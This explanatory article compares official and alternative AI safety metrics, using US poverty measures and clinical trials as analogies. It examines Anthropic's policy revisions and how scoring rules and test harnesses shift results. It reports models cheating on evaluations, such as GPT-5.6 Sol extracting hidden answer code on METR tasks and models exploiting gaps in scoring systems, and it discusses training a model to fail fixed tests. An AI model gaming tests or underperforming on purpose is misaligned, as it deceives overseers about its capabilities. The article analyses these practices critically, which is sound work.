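# Official and alternative AI safety metrics: reporting different figures to different audiences, and the gaming of a fixed metric

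## What an official safety metric is and who reads it

An official safety metric is the measure that a law, policy or public commitment designates for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs special safeguards. The metric includes its scoring rule, so "solves half the tasks at the first attempt" and "solves half the tasks within ten attempts" are different official metrics, even if the tasks are identical. Any other measure of the same risk or capability is an alternative estimate. Researchers, managers and outside reviewers often trust an alternative estimate more and use it for research, decisions or communication, while still using the official metric to settle formal questions, an arrangement called a metric split.

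The practice of keeping both an official and an alternative metric is much older than AI safety metrics. The United States has done this for poverty since 2011, and it is a useful example because the government does it openly, so every part is visible.

### The two American poverty rates

Every September the US Census Bureau publishes two national poverty rates for the previous year. For 2025, the official rate was 10.2%, or 34.5 million people, and the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) rate was 13.1%, according to WBOI's public radio report *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026).

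Mollie Orshansky, an analyst at the Social Security Administration, developed the official method for measuring poverty in the early 1960s. She started with the cost of a minimum food budget because nutritionists had an agreed standard for how much food a family needs, while no such standard existed for housing or transport. She multiplied that cost by three because a 1955 survey had found that families spent about a third of their income on food. The Census Bureau still uses her amounts, adjusted each year for inflation, and compares them with a family's cash income before tax. It doesn't count food assistance, housing subsidies or refundable tax credits. In 2024 the poverty line for a family of four was roughly $32,130 everywhere in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2024* (2026).

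The SPM bases its poverty line on what families spend now. The line is a share of median spending on food, clothing, shelter, utilities, telephone and internet, plus a fifth for other needs, adjusted for local housing costs. To calculate a family's income, the Census Bureau adds tax credits and the value of non-cash benefits, then subtracts taxes, work expenses, childcare and medical bills that the family pays itself. Unlike the official method, the SPM also treats unmarried partners who live together as one family.

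In 2024 the official US poverty rate was 10.6%, and the rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) was 12.9%. The two measures disagree about who is poor much more than this gap of 2.3 percentage points suggests. The Congressional Research Service counts 8.0 million people who were poor only under the official measure and 15.8 million who were poor only under the SPM. The measures also rank age groups differently. Children were the poorest group under the official measure, at 14.3% against 9.9% for people aged 65 and over. Under the SPM, older people were the poorest, at 15.0% against 13.4% for children, largely because they pay the highest medical bills.

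The two rates can also move differently. In 2024 the official rate fell by 0.4 points while the SPM rate showed no statistically significant change. A primary reason, according to the Census Bureau's *How Updating Annual Poverty Thresholds Impacts Poverty Rates* (2025), is that statisticians update the official poverty line for changes in prices and the SPM line for changes in what people spend. The same effect appeared in 2025, when the ordinary SPM rate barely moved but an "anchored" version, whose line rises only with inflation, fell along with the official rate, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Official Poverty Measure and Anchored Supplemental Poverty Measure Show Poverty Rate Declined* reports. Most of the difference between the two trends therefore has one known cause. A full, line-by-line explanation of why two figures for the same thing differ is called a reconciliation.

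Of the two measures, only the official one has formal force. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 14* (1978) required all executive agencies to use the official series for statistical purposes. It allowed other measures for research "so long as they are clearly distinguished from the standard data series". Grant programmes that distribute money according to the number of poor people also use the official lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Poverty Measurement* (2024). To decide whether a particular family qualifies for help, many programmes use the poverty guidelines, a simplified version of the official lines that the Department of Health and Human Services issues every January. Tens of millions of people are in programmes that depend on the guidelines, according to Wimer, Johnson and Smeeding's *A Guide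 to Interpreting Recent Developments to Poverty Measures* (2026). These programmes include Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and SNAP, the main food assistance programme. They use the guidelines this way even though the 1978 directive cautioned that the official poverty levels "were not developed for administrative use in any specific program".

Wimer and his co-authors write that specialists widely consider the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) better for tracking poverty, and a National Academies panel proposed in 2023 to rename it the Principal Poverty Measure. But the official measure affects who qualifies for aid. *The Effects of Elevating the Supplemental Poverty Measure* (Corinth, 2023) projected that switching to the SPM would raise the poverty guideline for a family of four by $6,400, or 20%, in 2024, making more people eligible.

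Changes to the SPM's survey and method have also left breaks in the series at 2013, 2017 and 2019, so comparisons across those years need care. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which calculates the SPM's poverty lines, corrected errors in six years of them. The revisions to the poverty rates were small. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the 2024 rate at 13.0% instead of 12.9% and lowers the rates for earlier years by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Using more inputs also adds more possible sources of error. For 2024 the SPM counted about $44.3 billion of SNAP benefits, while the programme's records show about $93.7 billion, because people under-report such benefits in surveys.

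An official metric needs more than accuracy. Manheim (2018) also asks in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* whether people can understand a metric, whether it produces a result quickly, whether it is fair to the people it affects, and whether someone with an interest in the result can corrupt it. An estimate that experts improve whenever better data arrive may be the most accurate in any given year and still be a poor official metric, because the people bound by it cannot tell in advance where they stand and can reopen every past decision after each revision.

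### Thresholds and gaming

The same terms apply to AI. Suppose a developer promises to release a new model only to customers it has vetted if the model solves at least 50 of a fixed set of 100 computer-hacking tasks at the first attempt. The number of tasks solved at the first attempt is the official metric. The developer's security staff may put little trust in this number and prefer an alternative estimate, the judgement of experienced hackers who have spent two weeks with the model.

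A threshold is the value or condition at which a metric triggers a duty or a safeguard. Here it is the 50 tasks, and for the poor family it is the income limit in the aid programme's rules. Some AI laws base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model rather than on a test.

Gaming means improving a metric's value without improving what the metric is meant to measure. A government could in principle game the official poverty measure by replacing food assistance with cash of the same value. The official rate would fall because the measure counts cash but not food assistance, though no family would have more to live on. In the hacking example, where a lower value is better, the developer could train its model to fail at those 100 tasks while leaving it able to do similar ones. Gaming does not require bad faith. Manheim observes that people who work under a metric almost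 always study it and drift, knowingly or not, towards satisfying its literal requirements.

The less directly a metric measures safety, the more room there is to game it, and AI safety metrics are often indirect. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on binary results such as pass or fail, regardless of how severe a failure would be. Many benchmarks measure a proxy for harm, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. The paper points out that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does, and warns that fixed metrics of this kind invite gaming.

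### Who reads the figures

Safety figures for AI models go to people with quite different decisions to make, and those decisions affect which figure is useful to them.

| Audience | What they decide | What they mainly read |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the developer | Whether to release a model, delay it or restrict it | Internal test results and drafts of the published documents |
| Outside reviewers | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Risk reports, sometimes in a fuller version, and in some cases the model itself |
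| Regulators | Whether a legal duty applies and whether the developer has met it | The safety framework and whatever filings the law requires |
| Investors and customers | Whether to put in money, or to trust the model with their own work and data | System cards, sales material and contracts |
| The public, including journalists and academics | How far to trust the developer and what rules to ask for | Published documents and press reports |

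A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards, and it usually contains the company's official metrics and thresholds. A system card, published when a model is released, describes the model's tests and safeguards. A risk report periodically assesses the risk from all of a developer's models and is often published with redactions. To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, a reader has to compare the rule in the framework with the result in the system card or risk report. If the test in the system card differs from the one in the framework, even just in the number of attempts, the reader can't make that comparison.

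A manager about to release a model wants the best available forecast of what it could do if misused, including guesses that staff could not defend in court. A regulator needs a number it can defend in a dispute with the developer's lawyers. Customers comparing two products want the same test run on both, and may accept a crude one. Different audiences can therefore receive different figures without anyone intending to deceive them. The Census Bureau gives a similar reason for publishing two poverty rates. Its fact sheet *Income, Poverty, and Health Insurance Coverage* recommends the official measure for following poverty over decades and the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) for seeing the effects of government programmes. In practice, AI developers differ in which figures they give each audience.

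### Three situations that look alike

When two people have different safety figures for the same model, it is usually for one of three reasons. These are easy to confuse but call for different responses.

**Two measures of the same quantity.** The Census Bureau can apply the official definition of poverty to more than one survey. For 2024, its usual survey gave a national rate of 10.6%, and the larger American Community Survey gave 12.1%. The surveys used the same definition but collected data differently, which produced a gap more than half as wide as the one between the official measure and the SPM. The AI equivalent is giving one model the same test in two harnesses, where a harness is the software that provides the model with tools, memory and instructions during the test. Two such figures need not mislead a reader who has both and knows how the testers got them, because the gap shows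 how much the result depends on the method. They become a problem when a developer sees both results and publishes only the one it prefers.

Two metrics can share a name but measure different things. The official U.S. poverty measure compares cash income with an old standard of need, while the Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) compares disposable resources with current spending. In AI, "risk" may mean all the harm a model could do, or it may mean marginal risk, the risk the model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world that already contains competitors' models. Total risk can be high while marginal risk is close to zero. Similarly, claims that AI "speeds up research" may refer to researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, or to the pace of the whole field, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take.

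In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic language. By refusal rate, the model looks almost equally safe in both categories. The researchers then multiplied the share of requests it did not refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations. They estimated that harmful exchanges occur in about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. Refusal rates and exposure rates can both be called "safety scores", but more testing will never make them agree because they measure different things. Of the three situations, this one misleads readers most easily because every number may be correct. The remedy is the one the budget office prescribed in 1978, a label that distinguishes the two measures.

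**One figure that only some audiences see.** A developer can also share a single measurement with some audiences and withhold it from others. Suppose the model in the hacking example scores 47 out of 100, and the developer gives outside reviewers the number but tells everybody else that the model "remained below the threshold". Both statements are true. Withholding a figure need not mislead, and there can be good reasons for it, such as when the details would help an attacker. It matters a good deal whether the developer marks the omission in the published document, and whether somebody with the power to object has seen the full version. It also matters what the reader has to decide, since a hospital considering whether to let the model into its computer network, for example, would want to know whether the score was 47 or 4.

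A developer can also combine the three. It could run two tests, call both results the "cyber risk score", and send one to the regulator and the other to investors. Each audience would have a figure that looks complete and nothing to compare it with.

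## Why fix a metric in advance and keep other estimates beside it

A regulator could deal with competing figures by allowing only one. It would then have to decide whether to update that figure as testing improves. If it never does, managers will judge new models by old tests. If it does, each update changes what the developer has promised, and the developer usually knows better than anyone which update would suit it. A metric split is a way around this choice, and the argument for it is short:

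1. A commitment constrains a developer only if the developer can't choose the test after seeing the result.
2. Knowledge about AI risks improves, so any test fixed today will eventually be worse than the best one available.
3. Whoever decides whether to release a model should use the best evidence there is.
4. So a developer should fix one metric for the commitment and use better estimates for its decisions.

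The conclusion follows only if the two uses are kept separate. Suppose the model in the hacking example solves 53 tasks, over the threshold, but the experienced hackers think it is harmless. If their opinion releases the developer from its promise to vet customers, fixing the metric achieved nothing. A split therefore needs a one-way rule under which an alternative estimate can justify adding safeguards but not cancelling those that the official metric has triggered. If the model solves only 47 tasks but alarms the hackers, the developer should vet its customers anyway. The drawback is that the developer will sometimes vet customers for a harmless model.

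AI tests go out of date quickly. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first safety framework, which required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep itself running. By October 2024 the company had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing instead (changelog, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Tests can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell a strong model from a stronger one (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

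In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks the policy named for testing autonomy with tasks it considered a stronger test. It listed this among the cases where it had not followed the letter of its own rules. Under a metric split, it could have run both sets, using the named tasks to determine whether it had kept its commitment and the new ones to judge the model.

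### The clinical trial as a model

Medicine has long used this arrangement. Before a drug company enrols patients in a trial of a new heart drug, it names a primary endpoint, the one outcome it will use to judge whether the trial has succeeded, such as the share of patients who die within twelve months. The trial's protocol also fixes how doctors will count deaths, which statistical test the company will use and how strong the result has to be. The company also measures other outcomes, such as hospital admissions, blood pressure and quality of life, and calls these secondary endpoints.

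A drug trial has to name one outcome in advance because a company that could choose the outcome after seeing the results would have a good chance of declaring success with a useless drug. Researchers commonly accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in no more than 5% of trials. If a trial measures five independent outcomes, a useless drug has a 23% chance of passing on at least one of them. With ten outcomes, the chance is 40%.

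The primary endpoint is the equivalent of the official metric, and it is rarely all a doctor wants to know. A doctor choosing a treatment for a frail patient will also look at side effects, secondary endpoints and the results of later studies. None of this changes whether the trial succeeded. If the drug failed to reduce deaths but seemed to reduce hospital admissions, the company can report that and run a new trial with admissions as the primary endpoint.

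Trials also allow amendments. Halfway through, researchers may learn of a better way to measure heart damage and want to change the endpoint. The change is credible if they record and date it before anyone has seen which patients did better. If they change the endpoint afterwards, other researchers will treat the finding only as a lead for further work.

Keeping to a metric fixed in advance is harder in AI than in drug trials. Unlike a trial, which ends, a safety framework covers one model after another, so there is always a recent result that might tempt the company to amend the rules. A drug company must also persuade an outside regulator, while an AI developer with a voluntary framework writes the rule, runs the test and decides whether the model passed.

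Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A drug company normally wants its trial to find an effect, and careless measurement tends to hide effects, so the company has a reason to measure well. An AI developer usually hopes its model will fail a test of dangerous capabilities, and careless testing makes failure more likely. In its review of the first year under its 2023 policy, Anthropic admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models as a result. The policy had set numerical requirements for testing, such as the share of computing power to use for drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it would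 expect from an attacker. A developer that wants to bind itself has to fix both the test and the effort that goes into it.

### What choosing afterwards is worth

The benefit of choosing afterwards depends on how many estimates a developer can choose from. Suppose a model's true risk score is 50, on a scale where higher is worse. Each estimate is correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 40 and 60.

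The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or 14.1. Its average size, ignoring its sign, is 14.1 × √(2/π), or 11.3. The lower estimate is on average half that distance below the midpoint of the two, and the midpoint averages 50, so the lower estimate averages 50 − 5.6 = 44.4. For *n* independent estimates, the lowest averages 50 − 10*c*, where *c* is the average value of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *c* is 0.564 for two draws, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten.

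Suppose also that a duty applies to any model that scores 40 or more. The model should be subject to it, by a margin of 10 points.

| Independent estimates | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that the lowest is below 40 | Chance that the mean of all is below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 44.4 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 38.4 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 34.6 | 82% | under 0.1% |

A developer that has five estimates and reports only the lowest will usually escape the duty. It doesn't have to falsify anything, since all five are real results. A team that checks every surprisingly high score for mistakes but accepts every low one unchecked will also push its results downward, even if it doesn't mean to.

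In practice the tests would probably share some errors, for example because the same staff ran them all, and this reduces the benefit of reporting the lowest estimate. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of five averages 41.8 instead of 38.4. A reader who knew that a developer had reported the lowest of five independent estimates could add 11.6 points back, but usually only the developer knows how many estimates there were.

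The same five estimates are very useful to somebody who reads them all, because their mean has a standard deviation of only 4.5 and almost never falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Discouraging developers from making additional estimates would therefore be a mistake. Fixing the official metric removes the bias from choosing among estimates, but not the noise. A single estimate named in advance still has a 16% chance of falling below 40 by luck, which is another reason for managers to look at the rest.

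### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

A developer can get a similar benefit by moving the threshold without changing any score. Readers can closely examine Anthropic's policy for this because it publishes its changes. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The original policy relied on tests that Anthropic had specified beforehand. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement for an affirmative case, an argument that a model is still far enough from a threshold. It gave good reasons for the change: predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" or be stricter than the danger warrants, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Since then Anthropic's thresholds have been descriptions of dangerous capabilities, and the company judges whether a model fits them. Changing a few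 words of a description can therefore decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has also changed the safeguards that a threshold triggers. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets the protection against theft required at the third of its AI Safety Levels. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had lowered its requirements just before it had to meet them.

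Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons threat behind the standard involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than from theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when no release depended on the answer.

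Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. The thresholds still have a formal role, because Anthropic must discuss in every risk report whether it believes it has crossed one and, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet the corresponding standard.

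The wording of two thresholds changed between version 3.0, version 3.1 and version 3.4:

| Version and date | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | The model can "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
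| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | No change | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The damage must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly |

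Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, changed the wording on novel weapons. One part of the threshold became easier to meet, because weapons as damaging as COVID-19 now count, where the old wording required far worse. But the part about the model's ability became much harder to meet. A model that halves the time a team of virologists needs would arguably "significantly help" them, which was the old requirement. The model now has to "functionally substitute" for a leading specialist, which means letting a team without one carry out the whole project from design to deployment.

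Anthropic presented version 3.1 as a clarification of its threshold for automated research. Some readers had taken the old wording to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, when Anthropic meant doubling the pace of AI progress. On its website the company called the revision a minor update, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Under one of these changes, a model could also cross the threshold by replacing the research staff.

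Version 3.4 made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index and still do, but would now improve by only 5 without AI tools. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the speed condition in version 3.1. It does not meet the one in version 3.4, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to detect when AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and that a steady pace is weak evidence of that. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

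Anthropic published a risk report under the new wording on 14 August 2026. It found that the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the revised threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The first half of that finding is close to the old wording, but it doesn't prove that the models would have crossed the old threshold, which also required weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording meant that Anthropic did not have to argue that point. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes.

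In a clinical trial, reviewers would next compare the date of the amendment with the date the researchers first saw the results. Outsiders can't do that here. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic introduced its latest automated test for this threshold on 28 May 2026, two days after the new wording took effect. The company may have written the wording and the test together as parts of one improvement, or it may have already known that its models were close to the old threshold. The policy's procedure for making changes doesn't show which happened. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting an oversight trust, and Anthropic may publish it as late as the day it takes effect.

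Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was always meant to be revisable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, says Anthropic had explicitly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but acknowledges that readers could easily have got a different impression. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, broadly accepts the case for flexibility. It would rather companies be honest about their constraints than make commitments they will not keep, but it fears that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

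Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes the other side in his review *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks a developer should honour a threshold even when it believes a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it shouldn't. He accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release is pending, and some willingness to accept the consequences of a rule that now looks foolish. He also objects to the new wording. He writes that replacing scarce experts is a sensible main scenario for novel weapons, but he worries about a test that ignores every other route.

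Anthropic may well be right about the wording. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify, and a threshold that every new model crosses gives little warning. But Mowshowitz has the stronger case on procedure. Anthropic could have adopted the new wording and, for at least one more report, also said whether its models met the old one. This would have added a few pages and shown readers how much of the reassuring result came from the models and how much from the revision.

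### Objections to keeping two sets of figures

A developer can use an official figure to avoid discussing its own experts' worries, because it can answer every question by saying, truthfully, that the model is below the threshold. Without an official metric, it would have to discuss what the experts found.

The one-way rule addresses this, because a reassuring official score doesn't rule out more safeguards if alternative estimates can add them. Anthropic has acted this way several times. Its Frontier Red Team explains that the company applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold then in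 force for automated research. It said that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had come to depend on more subjective assessments than it would like.

However, these choices were voluntary, and a company can reverse them. Anthropic did respond to the signs of uplift on novel weapons, with filters on biological topics that Mowshowitz calls draconian. But it also loosened biology safeguards on a public model in 2026, The Next Web reports, and its protection against theft remained at ASL-3. The shield objection therefore applies wherever the one-way rule is only a habit. Writing the rule down, though, would make developers act on more false alarms. If the official metric and one independent alternative each have a 16% chance of a false alarm, a developer that must act on either has a 29% chance of at least one. Developers may accept that risk for a safeguard that is easy to add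 and resist it for one that delays a release by months.

A second figure also lets a developer choose which number to give each audience. In the earlier example of two noisy estimates of a true score of 50, a developer could give the lower estimate to a regulator worried about danger and the higher one to an investor who hopes for a powerful model. On average, it would report 44.4 to the regulator and 55.6 to the investor, a gap of 11.3 points for the same model, without lying to either.

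Abolishing the official metric would not stop a developer from showing different figures to different audiences. Its staff run many tests, so it would still have several estimates and could pick freely among them. If one is fixed in advance, each audience knows which figure to ask for. An investor who receives an impressive score can ask for the official one too, and will notice if the developer doesn't supply it. This works only if the developer must give everyone the official figure, under the same label, whatever else it adds. Without that duty, separating official from alternative figures can make matters worse, because the "official" label lends authority to whichever audience's figure carries it.

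The remaining worry is that two figures will confuse the public. People want to know whether a model is dangerous, and "below the official threshold, but our experts are concerned" is harder to understand than a single rating. Journalists will often report only half of it.

A single rating can be just as confusing if its meaning shifts. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) put the rise in its headline. But Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Mowshowitz adds that he knows of no strict definition of "very low" or "low". A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether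 the models became more dangerous or the company became more cautious. A fixed measure reported beside the current judgement would have helped the reader distinguish these two explanations.

An author can publish two versions of a judgement without confusing readers if they are properly labelled. While reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR learned that the company intended to revise it. METR (2026) published one review of the report as received and another that accounted for the expected changes, listed the differences between the two reviews in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the original.

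## Why one AI model can have several defensible scores

The noisy estimates in the last section differed only by chance, so averaging them helped. Two figures for the same model can also differ in ways that averaging doesn't remove, because the testers made different choices about how to score cheating, what software to run the model in, whether to leave its safeguards on, and what to compare its risk with.

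### Scoring rule: GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can do by how long those tasks take people. METR measures it with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records their times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

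The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need, and models usually finish a task several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

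In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring such attempts:

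| How the rule treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The results are this far apart because they come from a logistic curve, on which the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Its log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.41 over four doublings, or 0.45 per doubling. They reach zero, a 50% chance of success, after 3.1 doublings, so the horizon is 8.5 hours. If the tester now counts some cheating as success and the score on the 16-hour tasks rises to 60%, the horizon becomes 50 hours. At 70% it is more than 1,200 hours, even though the model has never attempted a task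 longer than 16 hours.

METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, which rules out two of the three values for Sol. It does not consider the remaining value robust either, because the result depends heavily on how testers detect and treat cheating. The amount of cheating can also change with the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task.

Each rule also has its own bias. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit under the standard rule, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving out cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. For Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

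METR instead based its overall judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

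The highest value alone, 270 hours, would badly mislead a customer who wants to hand over long projects. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is nearly seven working weeks. The standard value is a better guide to how much honest work the model will do. But a regulator who received only that value would see a model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and would not learn that it might be much more capable or that it often cheats. The second omission is probably more serious, because a model that looks for ways round the rules of a test may also do so at work.

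The choice of rule matters much less for a model that seldom cheats. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, later measured how often various models exploited gaps in a scoring system across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If those rates carried over to METR's tasks, Astra's horizon would be about the same under all three rules, while Gemini's would depend almost entirely on the rule.

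Besides deciding how to treat cheating, testers must choose the shape of the curve they fit to the results. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, which predicted the results better. On this curve, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

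Another choice is who does the scoring. METR's tasks have automatic checks, and it has found that models do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole. In November 2026 it published results that included more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

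### Harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built to manage memory. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The higher-scoring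 run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

Both figures are the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort, and picking the best run can overstate a model's performance. But the harness affected the score more than the effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

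OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued in July that the usual harness was unfair to OpenAI's models because it discarded their reasoning after every move, so they had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's own products do neither. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

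This is a good argument if the aim is to find out what a customer will get from the model. ARC Prize aims to compare models from different developers, and it treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test. It also believes that a future AI with general, human-level ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results on its leaderboard, with labels.

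OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was less careful about the comparison. It said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and a footnote disclosed that OpenAI had used its own harness, with two settings changed to "better match real-world performance". But the table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. A reader would conclude that Astra scored almost 13 times as high as Sol. On the like-for-like figures it scored eight times as high, still a large improvement. Journalists repeated the mismatched pair, including some at The Next Web, as its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits.

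The 99.9% can also mislead readers about how models compare. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, the 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the leaderboard disappears once each model has a harness that suits it. The high scores would then show that both models can do the task, but not which is better.

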